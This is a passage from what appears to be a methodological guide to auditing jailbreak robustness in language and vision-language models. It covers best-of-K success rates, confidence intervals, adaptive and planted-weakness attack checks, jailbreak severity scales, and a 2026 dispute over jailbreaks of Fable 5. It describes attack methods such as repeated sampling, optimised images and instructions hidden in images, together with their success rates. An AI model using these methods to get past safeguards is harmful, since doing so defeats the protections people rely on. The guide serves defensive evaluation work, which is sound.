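The chance of success also varies between requests. Two models could both have a one-shot attack success rate of 1% on the same 100 requests. The first might have a 1% chance of failing on every request, while the second always fails on one request and never on the other 99. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker will have succeeded on about 63 requests with the first model and one with the second.

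Putting the average rate into the formula would give 63% for both models, but this overstates the best-of-K rate when the chances of success differ between requests. The average is also misleading because anyone who wants help with the second model's one weak request will get it on the first try. Auditors should therefore report how successes are spread across requests as well as the average.

The effect of repeated attempts depends on how the chance of success varies across requests, as well as on its average. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely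 to succeed, while others went from almost no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but many of the requests with a small chance succeeded over 49 attempts.

### 392 answers against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack on Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.31 for GCG, a text attack that optimises a string of characters added to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues worked out what each rate measured.

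Huang and colleagues' attack leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model samples its answer. It sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model chose the most promising answer, and the judge labelled that one. GCG produced only one answer per request, using the string from the last of its 500 optimisation steps.

So 0.89 is roughly a best-of-392 rate, while 0.31 is a one-shot rate. With 392 attempts, a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the strings from its earlier steps.

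Other counts are also called ASR. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 36 variants of one text attack on Mistral-7B. The best variant succeeded on 81% of requests and the average variant on about a fifth as many, but for every request, at least one of the 36 variants succeeded. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a rate that counts a request only if every attempt succeeds, the opposite of a best-of-K rate, so it falls as attempts are added. This rate is useful for finding attacks that work reliably, but it would badly understate the risk from someone who needs only one success.

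### Repeating the plain request

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested repetition without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% succeeded at least once. Chu and colleagues, who published those requests, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, and below 60% for most of the others. Their baseline had given each plain request only one attempt.

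We can conclude little from the five-point gap because the two studies used different judges. The 83% figure also warrants some caution, because a model could answer some of these requests without breaking the policy, and an attacker could reproduce the test only on a system that lets users raise the temperature that far.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the idea at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models. They used 50 harmful requests, again with no attack. With one attempt each, none succeeded on Llama 2 7B. With 100 attempts each, the result depended on the judge:

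| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Language model with a rubric | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | About 42% |

Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent, but even the lowest figure is far above zero. Testing each request once would have made this model look much safer than it was.

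Every attack needs a repeated-sampling baseline, in which auditors try the plain request as many times as the attack, under the same settings. Without this baseline, they can't separate the effect of the attack from the effect of trying again.

Recent image studies still compare attacks that were given unequal numbers of attempts. *Conceal, Reconstruct, Jailbreak* (2026) gave its randomised attacks five tries at each of 750 requests and counted a success if any try worked, while the fixed attacks in the comparison got one try. On GPT-5.4-nano, its best attack scored 74.67% and the best fixed attack 14.40%, a lead of about 60 points. Its best attack averaged 34.21% on a single try, which reduces the lead to about 20 points.

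Those figures also imply that some requests were much harder to break than others. If every request had a 34.21% chance of being broken on each try, five tries would have broken 88% of them instead of 75%.

### How success grows with attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed that repeating a harmful request with small random changes can jailbreak a model. For VLMs, they wrote each of 159 requests in an image and varied the look of the text and background, making up to 7,200 attempts per request and stopping if the model complied. They reviewed the flagged answers by hand.

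| Model | Requests broken within 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 88% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% |

Varying the images mattered, because sending Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same image of each request 500 times produced no harmful answers. Prompts that had succeeded worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent them again. The attack also worked less well on these models with images than with text, since the text version got harmful answers to 87% of requests on GPT-4o with the same number of attempts.

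These models are now obsolete, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. The way success grows with the number of attempts is still useful to know, because testing thousands of attempts per request is expensive. Hughes and colleagues found that this growth was close to a power law. Using the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the image results at 7,200 attempts with an average error of 6.3 percentage points.

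Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, explained the curve by the spread of chances across requests. Easy requests fall early, and later growth depends on how many of the rest have a small chance of success. They fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to those chances. If n is the number of attempts tested and N the larger number of interest, the forecast is

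best-of-N rate ≈ 1 − (1 − best-of-n rate) × (n / N)^a

where a comes from the fitted distribution and is smaller when more requests have a chance close to zero. Suppose 40% of requests fall within 100 attempts and a is 0.3. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%. In Feng and colleagues' text tests, forecasts of this kind from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

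Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent *a* is constant. On five small open text models, it drifted as attempts increased, and a statistical model that allowed for this drift predicted results at 10,000 attempts from 100 or fewer. If Biroli is right, a forecast with a fixed exponent will eventually understate the attacker's success. Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were indeed too low for the models easiest to break. However, most of Biroli's tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do.

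Biroli also treats a request that never succeeded as one that hasn't succeeded yet, much as a medical study treats a patient who is still alive when the study ends. An auditor who counted those requests as permanently safe would forecast too little growth. Neither method accounts for an attacker who learns from each refusal, so forecasts can help auditors plan a larger test but can't replace one.

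### Curves of success against budget

A budget curve shows an attack's success rate at every number of attempts up to a limit. It is more informative than a single rate because the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 text attacks using the same number of calls to the target model. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a language model to refine its prompts, led Best-of-N, which tries random variations of a prompt, by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. An attacker who expects the provider to close their account quickly would prefer TAP, while one with unlimited accounts would do slightly better with Best-of-N.

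Attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can require different amounts of computation. In the study by He et al., ReNeLLM needed the fewest target calls, averaging 3.9 per request, but made many calls to its own attacker model. They therefore count the two kinds of call separately.

Differences between models can also shrink as the budget grows. *SceneJail* (2026), an attack that uses video, varied the number of scenarios it could try per request:

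| Model | One scenario | Up to five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 85.87% | 94.53% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 78.27% | 94.53% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 70.53% | 93.73% |

With one scenario, InternVL3.5 looks 15 points safer than Qwen2.5-VL. With five, the difference is less than one point.

The ranking of defences can also change with the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues compared SAGE, which has a model assess each request before answering it, with a separate classifier that screens requests. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts per request, SAGE had failed at least once on 12 of the 100 requests and the classifier on 10. This happened because SAGE's rare failures were spread over more requests, while the classifier repeatedly let the same few through.

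The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) uses a budget curve. OpenAI's automated attackers converse with the model and adjust their strategy to its answers. The model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. The pass rate is therefore 100% minus the best-of-n attack success rate (ASR), so a model that passes 90% of the time at n = 50 has a best-of-50 ASR of 10%. The pass rate cannot rise as n grows. OpenAI reports that Astra does better than its earlier models on this measure.

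Auditors can draw the whole curve from one batch of attempts if the attempts are interchangeable. Suppose they make M attempts at a request and k succeed. The chance that a random selection of N attempts includes at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from M. With two successes in ten attempts, the best-of-three rate for that request is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Averaging over requests gives one point on the curve. The program has to continue after its first success, or k will be unknown. The method doesn't suit an attacker that revises its attempts, because their order matters.

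*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing attempt budgets before the test so that nobody can pick the most flattering point afterwards. It also recommends reporting how varied the attempts were, because 100 near-copies and 100 different ideas produce different curves.

### Confidence intervals

The requests in an audit are a sample, and another sample would give a somewhat different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If auditors repeated the audit many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

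The textbook interval for a rate r measured on n requests is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n). If 12 of 120 requests succeed, it runs from 4.6% to 15.4%. It works badly near 0% and 100%, where many safety results lie. With no successes, it shrinks to exactly zero, as if the auditors were certain. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defences against text attacks, uses the Wilson interval for this reason:

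[ r + z²/2n ± z √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives 5.8% to 16.7% for 12 successes in 120 requests, and 0% to 3.1% for none.

Intervals also help auditors avoid overinterpreting small changes. OpenAI notes, for example, that Astra's lower score on hateful content in its image tests isn't statistically significant. The decline could be due to chance, but the result doesn't prove that the new model is as safe as the old one. Intervals cover only sampling error, not judge error or badly chosen requests.

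### Why more attempts aren't more requests

Suppose auditors make ten attempts at each of 120 requests, and the same 12 requests succeed all ten times, giving 120 successes in 1,200 attempts. The repeats add no information about how common such requests are, so the margin should be based on 120 requests, which gives a success rate of 10% ± 5.4 points. Treating the attempts as 1,200 independent results would wrongly narrow the margin to ±1.7 points.

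Most cases fall between these extremes. If ρ measures how alike the results for one request are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical, then K attempts at each of n requests are worth about

nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent results. With ρ = 0.3, the 1,200 attempts are worth about 324. More attempts give a better estimate of each request's own chance of success, but only more requests can show how typical those requests are.

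The bootstrap is a practical solution. A program draws 120 requests at random from the 120 tested, allowing repeats and keeping each request's attempts together, and recalculates the success rate. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Biroli resamples requests, as do He and colleagues. The error bars in Hughes and colleagues' study come from reshuffling the attempts within a fixed set of requests, so they reflect random variation between attempts but not the uncertainty from the choice of requests.

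### When nothing succeeds

If an attack fails on all n independent requests, the true success rate could still be above zero. To find a 95% upper bound, auditors look for the rate p at which a run of n failures would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1% after 300 requests with no successes, and about 3% after 100. Zhang and colleagues give 3.6% for the second case because they use a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

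The n in the rule is the number of independent requests. If ten attempts at each of 30 requests all fail, n is still 30, so the upper bound on the best-of-ten success rate is 3/30, or 10%. Rewording each request ten times wouldn't raise n to 300 either.

The bound applies only to the attack the auditors ran, with the number of attempts they allowed, on requests from the same distribution as those they tested.

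### A worked results table

A hypothetical audit tests a VLM on 300 independent requests, with 20 attempts at each request in every condition. Attack A sends the same picture each time, while Attack B changes its picture. People have checked all the labels, and the program continues making attempts after a success.

| Condition | Requests broken | One-shot rate (95% interval) | Best of 5 | Best of 20 (95% interval) |
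|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no image | 60 | 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) | 5.0% | 20% (16–25%) |
| Plain request, blank image | 54 | 1.0% (0.7–1.3%) | 4.9% | 18% (14–23%) |
| Attack A, bare model | 36 | 10.0% (6.8–13.2%) | 11.9% | 12% (9–16%) |
| Attack B, bare model | 210 | 10.0% (9.1–10.9%) | 39.4% | 70% (65–75%) |
| Attack B, full product | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% (upper bound 1%) |

The one-shot rate averages over all 20 attempts, and its interval treats each request's success rate as one result. The best-of-20 intervals use the Wilson formula, except for the last row, which uses the rule of three.

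Attacks A and B have the same one-shot success rate, but retrying helps B much more. Attack A succeeded on all 20 attempts for 24 requests and on half of them for another 12, so retrying lets it succeed on few additional requests. Attack B succeeded two or four times on each of 210 requests, so an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed on most of them. The uncertainty interval for A's one-shot rate is also more than three times as wide as B's, because A's successes come from so few requests.

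Attack A is ten times as effective as the plain request if someone has only one attempt. With 20 attempts, it is less effective than repeating the plain request, which succeeds on 20% of the requests. The auditors would have missed this if they had tried each plain request only once.

The full product withstood Attack B on all 300 requests, but the attack's true best-of-20 success rate could still be as high as 1%. The table gives no estimate for an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts or designs a new attack around the product's filters.

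## Telling a robust model from a weak attack

If an attack succeeds on 2% of requests, we can't tell from that rate alone whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. Perhaps almost no input would get harmful help from the model, or perhaps many would and the attack missed them.

### Text attacks that missed known solutions

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) had trouble telling a robust model from a weak attack when they tested two automated text attacks, ARCA and GBDA. Each attack could add up to 30 tokens to a conversation to try to make a chatbot produce a chosen toxic phrase. On Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, ARCA succeeded at most 8% of the time and GBDA at most 1%.

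To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the researchers built tests that were certain to have a solution. They took a piece of text and tried putting every short sequence of tokens in front of it, or a random million if there were too many. For example, a model almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but if the text before it is "The first name [", the model will probably close the bracket instead. The researchers made a rare continuation like this the target of the attack. Their search had already found an input that produced it, so a strong enough attack should find one too.

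| Method | Solved with the original number of tokens | Solved with ten times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 100% |
| ARCA | 11.1% | 30.6% |
| GBDA | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Brute force took a lot of computation, so they ran these tests only on GPT-2, a small older model. They argued that attacks that fail on an easy model are unlikely to succeed on a harder one. An attack could fail these tests and still be good at jailbreaks, because the tests require an exact and very unlikely output. But ARCA missed nearly nine in ten solutions known to exist, so its failures on Vicuna were poor evidence of Vicuna's robustness.

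Carlini and colleagues then optimised images on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, and every attack produced the chosen phrase. MiniGPT-4 is built on Vicuna, a language model that had looked robust to text attacks but was easy to control through images. They conjectured that better text attacks would also work. GCG, a much stronger text attack, appeared the following month.

These models are long obsolete, and the success criterion was loose. An answer that swore and then said it was joking still counted. The argument applies to any audit with a low success rate, though. If v is the share of requests that some allowed input would break, and d is the share of those that the attack actually breaks, then

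measured success rate = v × d

If an attack succeeds on none of 300 requests, the rule of three puts the measured rate below about 1%. If the attack finds 90% of the jailbreaks that exist (d = 0.9), the true rate v is at most 1.1%. If it finds 11%, as ARCA did in the tests above, v could be as high as 9%. Auditors rarely know d, but they can look for signs that it is low.

### Attacking a model with a known weakness

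A direct way to test an attack is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) did this for defended image classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. For each test picture, they replaced the classifier's last layer with a new one, trained to give one label to the picture and slightly altered copies of it, and a different label to some copies at the edge of the perturbation bound. An adversarial image therefore had to exist within the bound. They also tried random changes to make sure the test wasn't too easy.

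They tested the attacks used in the original evaluations of 13 published defences. In 11 cases, the attack was too weak to pass. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and stronger attacks broke the other two. A failed test means the original evaluation gives no reason to trust the defence, though it doesn't prove that the defence is bad.

An auditor with a VLM's weights could adapt the idea by training a copy of the model to comply when given certain images within the bound. The weakness would have to be broad enough for a reasonable search to find; otherwise, even a good attack would fail.

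A simpler check is to run the attack on a model that others have already broken. This model must refuse the plain requests, or the attack would seem to work even if it did nothing. An earlier version of the target is a good choice because the same code will usually run on both. If the attack should succeed often on the weak model but works on only 3% of requests, the auditors need to repair it before drawing any conclusion about the target.

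Testing an attack on an old, weak model can expose faulty code, but it can't show that the method is out of date. The 2023 image attack by Qi and colleagues works well on MiniGPT-4 but almost never on Qwen2-VL-7B, which other attacks break easily. Early attempts to transfer jailbreak images between VLMs failed, but later attacks partly succeeded, which is another reason to be cautious about calling a model robust because an attack failed.

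### Watching the loss

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list many signs of a faulty attack in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They wrote the list for image classifiers, but most of the checks also make sense for VLMs. They warn against following the list mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every check.

In a gradient attack, the loss should mostly fall as the optimiser works. If it never moves, the gradient may not be reaching the pixels. For instance, the standard image-processing code for Qwen2.5-VL includes operations that block gradients. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore used an equivalent version without them for the optimisation, then tested the finished images with the original code so that a difference between the two versions couldn't produce a false success.

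If the loss jumps up and down, the optimiser may be taking steps that are too large. If the loss is still falling when the search ends, the search was probably too short. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking whether the success rate rises. They mention cases that needed a million steps. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu, 2021) proposes six indicators that let a program detect such problems.

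Sometimes the loss falls a long way but the model still gives no harmful help, because the target text was a poor stand-in for a real answer. More optimization steps won't fix that, so the auditors need different targets.

### Loosening the limits

As the perturbation bound loosens, an attack's success rate should rise or stay level, apart from small dips due to chance. Bailey and colleagues' jailbreak attack failed this check because its success rate fell when they removed the bound.

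Carlini and colleagues expect attacks on image classifiers to reach 100% success when there is no limit on how much the image can change, since the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. No picture is guaranteed to jailbreak a VLM, so a success rate that levels off at 60% is a reason to try other attacks but doesn't prove that the test was flawed.

A rate that stays low as the bound loosens is better evidence of robustness than a low rate at one small bound. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested VLMs with vision encoders trained on adversarial images. These models produced much less toxic text than ordinary ones at every attack strength, even though the attacker had their weights. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) describes a similar test with a bound of 128/255, half the range of each pixel value.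 But that test used the 2023 attack, which would also have made Qwen2-VL-7B look safe.

More attempts should raise the attacker's success rate. If the rate is the same after 100 attempts as after one, the auditors may have sent identical inputs at temperature zero, or 100 attempts may be too few to show a difference. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li tested text-based agents against an attacker that changes its approach after each response. When they counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was 0% to 1%.

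Finally, an attacker with access to the model's gradients should do better than one without it. If random noise or a black-box attack succeeds on requests where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack has a problem. The 2023 attack failed this check on Qwen2-VL-7B, where it did worse than requests with no attack. Auditors should compare results request by request, because two attacks with the same average success rate can succeed on different requests.

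### Checking the image that reaches the model

An attack image can also fail because the product altered it before the model received it. In *Seeing No Evil*, even light JPEG compression cut the success rate from 92% to 6%, and shrinking the images to 90% of their size cut it to 10%. *MissClick* (2026) describes images that make computer-operating agents click in the wrong place. On one model, compression or blurring reduced the attack's success rate from about 75% to below 21%.

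Other attacks lose much less of their effect when images are processed. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) tested altered figures that raise the scores an AI reviewer gives to scientific papers. One attack raised scores by 12.2 points with the original files and by 8.9 points after resizing and compression. Auditors therefore have to measure this loss for each attack and product.

Auditors can ask the developer for the exact image that reached the model, then test both it and the original file on the bare model. If the original succeeds 90% of the time and the processed version 6%, the attack's success rate on the product is low because processing damaged the image. The auditors can then optimise a new image with the same processing included.

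### Holding one attacker back

While developing an audit, auditors choose attacks, adjust them and drop the ones that seem not to work, so the final success rate may depend heavily on those choices. To check this, they can set aside one attack of a different kind and run it only at the end, preferably with someone else in charge of it.

If the main attacks succeed on 3% of requests and the held-out attack succeeds on 40%, the 3% reflected weak attacks rather than a robust model. If the held-out attack succeeds on only 4%, the auditors can be somewhat more confident that the model is robust. The held-out attack has to differ substantially from the main ones, because a second gradient attack with nearly the same method will probably miss the same jailbreaks.

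Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, show how much a single attack can miss. They tested 11 ways of disguising harmful requests, five in text and six in images, on two open VLMs protected by a filter. With the best filter for each model, the average attack succeeded on 17% of requests for one model and 20% for the other, while at least one of the 11 attacks succeeded on 66% and 82%, respectively. Different attacks succeeded on different requests, so an attacker who could choose among them would succeed about four times as often as the average attack.

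### Why defences need adaptive attacks

Developers usually build a defence with existing attacks in mind, so it isn't surprising when those attacks fail. An attacker who knows how the defence works will instead design an attack to get around it, which is called an adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets that are easy to replace, such as a new random number drawn for each input. Cryptographers make the same assumption when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret.

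Malik and colleagues also tested a defence that randomly transforms each image before an ordinary VLM receives it. On captioning and question answering, this made the ordinary model about as robust as the ones with specially trained encoders. But the attacker had the model's weights and didn't know about the transformations, so this result is much weaker evidence than the results for the trained encoders. An adaptive attacker would look for an image that works under many random transformations. Auditors can first check that the attack works with a fixed transformation, then make the transformation random again. If the attack fails with a fixed transformation, something other than the randomness stopped it.

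In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted attacks to 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates in most of the original evaluations were near zero.

Developers face the same problem when they test their own models. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports very high scores on two prompt injection tests but says that "these evaluations overrepresent robustness" because OpenAI can test only the attacks it knows about. The tests also came from the same data as the training examples. OpenAI was writing about instructions hidden in emails and the outputs of other programs, but its reasoning applies equally to image jailbreaks.

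### Scoring robustness without an attack

Li, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Retention Score*, try to avoid the problem by measuring robustness without running an attack. Their method for images has four steps:

1. An image generator makes many pictures similar to a chosen one, such as a portrait.
2. The VLM receives each picture with a set of prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.
3. A classifier gives each answer a probability of being non-toxic and a probability of being toxic.
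4. A program subtracts the second probability from the first, replaces negative results with zero, averages them and multiplies by √(π/2), or about 1.25.

MiniGPT-4's average margin, for example, was 0.46, so its score was 1.25 × 0.46 ≈ 0.58. According to the accompanying theorem, if the number of generated pictures is unlimited, no change to the image smaller than the score can make a non-toxic answer toxic. The size of a change is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

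Li and colleagues compared the score with Qi and colleagues' attack at a bound of 16/255.

| Model | Retention Score | Attack success rate | Minutes to compute the score | Minutes to run the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.577 | 42.5% | 43 | 507 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.513 | 50.0% | 106 | 493 |
| LLaVA | 0.243 | 58.4% | 33 | 1,005 |

The score is much quicker to compute, needs only black-box access and ranks the models in the same order as the attack. But with only three models, a random ranking would match one time in six. The two measures also disagree within LLaVA's results, where portraits of men had the lowest score of the four groups of pictures, which should mean the highest risk, but also the lowest attack success rate.

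The guarantee covers only tiny changes. The score can't exceed 1.25, even if every answer is perfectly harmless. An attack that changes every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 16/255 has an L2 norm of

16/255 × √150,528 ≈ 24

which is about 19 times the largest change that the score could ever cover. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 1.25 would alter each pixel value by less than one of its 256 levels. A perfect score therefore couldn't rule out the attack in the table, let alone an unrestricted image or a picture of a written request.

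The argument for the guarantee also has gaps. The score is an average over pictures and prompts, so prompts with large margins can hide one with almost none. The proof also relies on a result about random noise added directly to a model's input. This method puts the noise into the image generator, while the attacker changes the finished picture, and the proof doesn't show why the result still holds.

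The score also depends on the image generator and the toxicity classifier, which could count polite instructions for a crime as non-toxic. Filters can raise the score close to its maximum. Gemini Pro Vision scored 0.247 with its adjustable filter off and 1.245 on the strictest setting, partly because Li and colleagues counted every blocked prompt as completely non-toxic. An auditor could use the score to decide which of several models to attack first, but a high score is not a reason to skip the attacks.

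## From findings to fixes and a release decision

By the end of testing, auditors may have hundreds of confirmed failures, and the developer may have time to fix only a few of the causes before launch. Success rates alone are a poor guide to which causes to fix first. Suppose one image attack gets a model to describe common invoice scams on 40% of requests, and another gets it to write a convincing forged bank letter on 2%. The letter is the more urgent problem because newspapers already describe the scams. An attacker who can keep retrying may also have a much higher than 2% chance of eventually getting the letter.

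### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Software security has a widely used severity score, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI developers had no agreed equivalent in mid-2026, when Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with industry partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also proposed a rating system modelled on the software score.

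Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
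- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to get from knowing the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score 0.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough alone, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse when combined with other open findings.

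Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. When the flaw became public in December 2021, no other tool could find it, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain and rates CJS-0.

Severity scores can therefore go out of date, and auditors should check them again just before release. Uncomfortably, weak safeguards elsewhere also lower the score, because a jailbreak gains the attacker little if a rival's model gives the same help without one.

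Adding the axes together can also rank a jailbreak that gives slight help above one that gives experts real help. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives experts real help but is narrow, difficult and secret might score 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5, while one that gives slight help but is broad, easy and public might score 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 12. Correcting this depends on someone using the power to raise a finding's level.

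Auditors can sort findings by severity level, then order those within each level by success rate. Multiplying severity by success rate to get a single ranking would count some of the same evidence twice, because a jailbreak that needs many retries already scores lower for ease of weaponisation.

Scoring ease of weaponisation separately from discoverability suits optimised images, because making one takes skill and access to a model's weights, but anyone can upload the finished file. A reliable universal image would score high on ease of weaponisation, which assumes that the attacker already has the technique, but low on discoverability until somebody posted the file online.

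### Harms other than cyberattacks

Anthropic's scale would need changes for most of the harms in a VLM audit. The company's list of what its cyber classifiers cover leaves out fraud and scams that don't involve malware, the main concern in the invoice example.

The biggest problem is capability gain. Anyone can write a cruel message about a named person without a model's help, so a jailbreak that produced one would provide no capability gain and would score CJS-0. For harassment, the scale would have to start with the harm to the victim. For biology, auditors would compare the model's answer with what textbooks, published research and other models provide, and specialists would have to judge whether it was correct. A planted image needs another starting point, because the attacker wants the assistant to do something and may learn nothing from it.

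For the invoice assistant, the axes might become:

| Axis | Dishonest customer | Dishonest supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help beyond public templates and ordinary document editors | Money or private data that the honest customer could lose |
| Breadth | Kinds of document and payment | Customers and questions on which one image works |
| Ease of weaponisation | Prompting skill and retries needed | Whether the image works first time, after the product has resized it |
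| Discoverability | Whether the technique is public | Whether suppliers can practise on the same model |

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from a US think tank, proposes four axes for rating jailbreaks that aren't limited to cybersecurity: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is how many harmful requests the jailbreak works on, within and across domains. Depth is whether it works for only one reply or lasts through a long conversation or agent task. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. Depth would be a useful addition for VLM agents, since an image that changes one answer is usually less dangerous than one that controls the next fifty actions.

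### What counted as a jailbreak of Fable 5

In June 2026, people who disagreed about what a jailbreak is drew opposite conclusions from the same events, and a widely used model went offline for over two weeks.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It shared an underlying model with the more restricted Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards, including separate classifiers that blocked requests for dangerous help with cyberattacks. Soon afterwards, Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives and claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had coaxed the model past its conversational refusals without defeating the classifiers, that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only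 public information.

Amazon researchers had separately found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

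Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Whether either claim was a jailbreak depends on the definition:

| Definition of success | Pliny's examples | Amazon's technique |
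|---|---|---|
| The model gave an answer that it should have refused or blocked | Yes, where the answer came from Fable 5 | Yes |
| The request got past the cyber classifiers | No, according to Anthropic | Yes |
| The answer gave dangerous help that weaker models couldn't | No, according to Anthropic | No, according to Anthropic |

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) takes the broader view that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days," although nothing serious had happened by the last definition in the table.

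Anthropic's explanation relies on what it calls a safety margin. It had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. In its view, Amazon's technique reached only this margin. The distinction is reasonable, and auditors should make it too when they test a cautious filter. But showing that other models could match the reported outputs doesn't show that the technique couldn't have produced anything worse. Testing that would take a separate search. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the answer. The government had its own reasons for caution, and CNAS noted in late June that the severity was still contested.

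Organizations also define "universal jailbreak" differently. Anthropic has used "highly effective universal jailbreak" for one that extracts detailed, accurate answers to most questions within a domain. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of requests in a domain. CNAS uses the term for added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. An attack that gets detailed, accurate answers to 60% of biology requests therefore meets Anthropic's definition but not FAR.AI's. A release rule such as "no universal jailbreaks" needs to state what share of requests an attack must succeed on to count as universal.

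Auditors can avoid some disputes by recording which model produced each answer. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so an answer in the Fable 5 app didn't necessarily come from Fable 5.

### Adding a classifier

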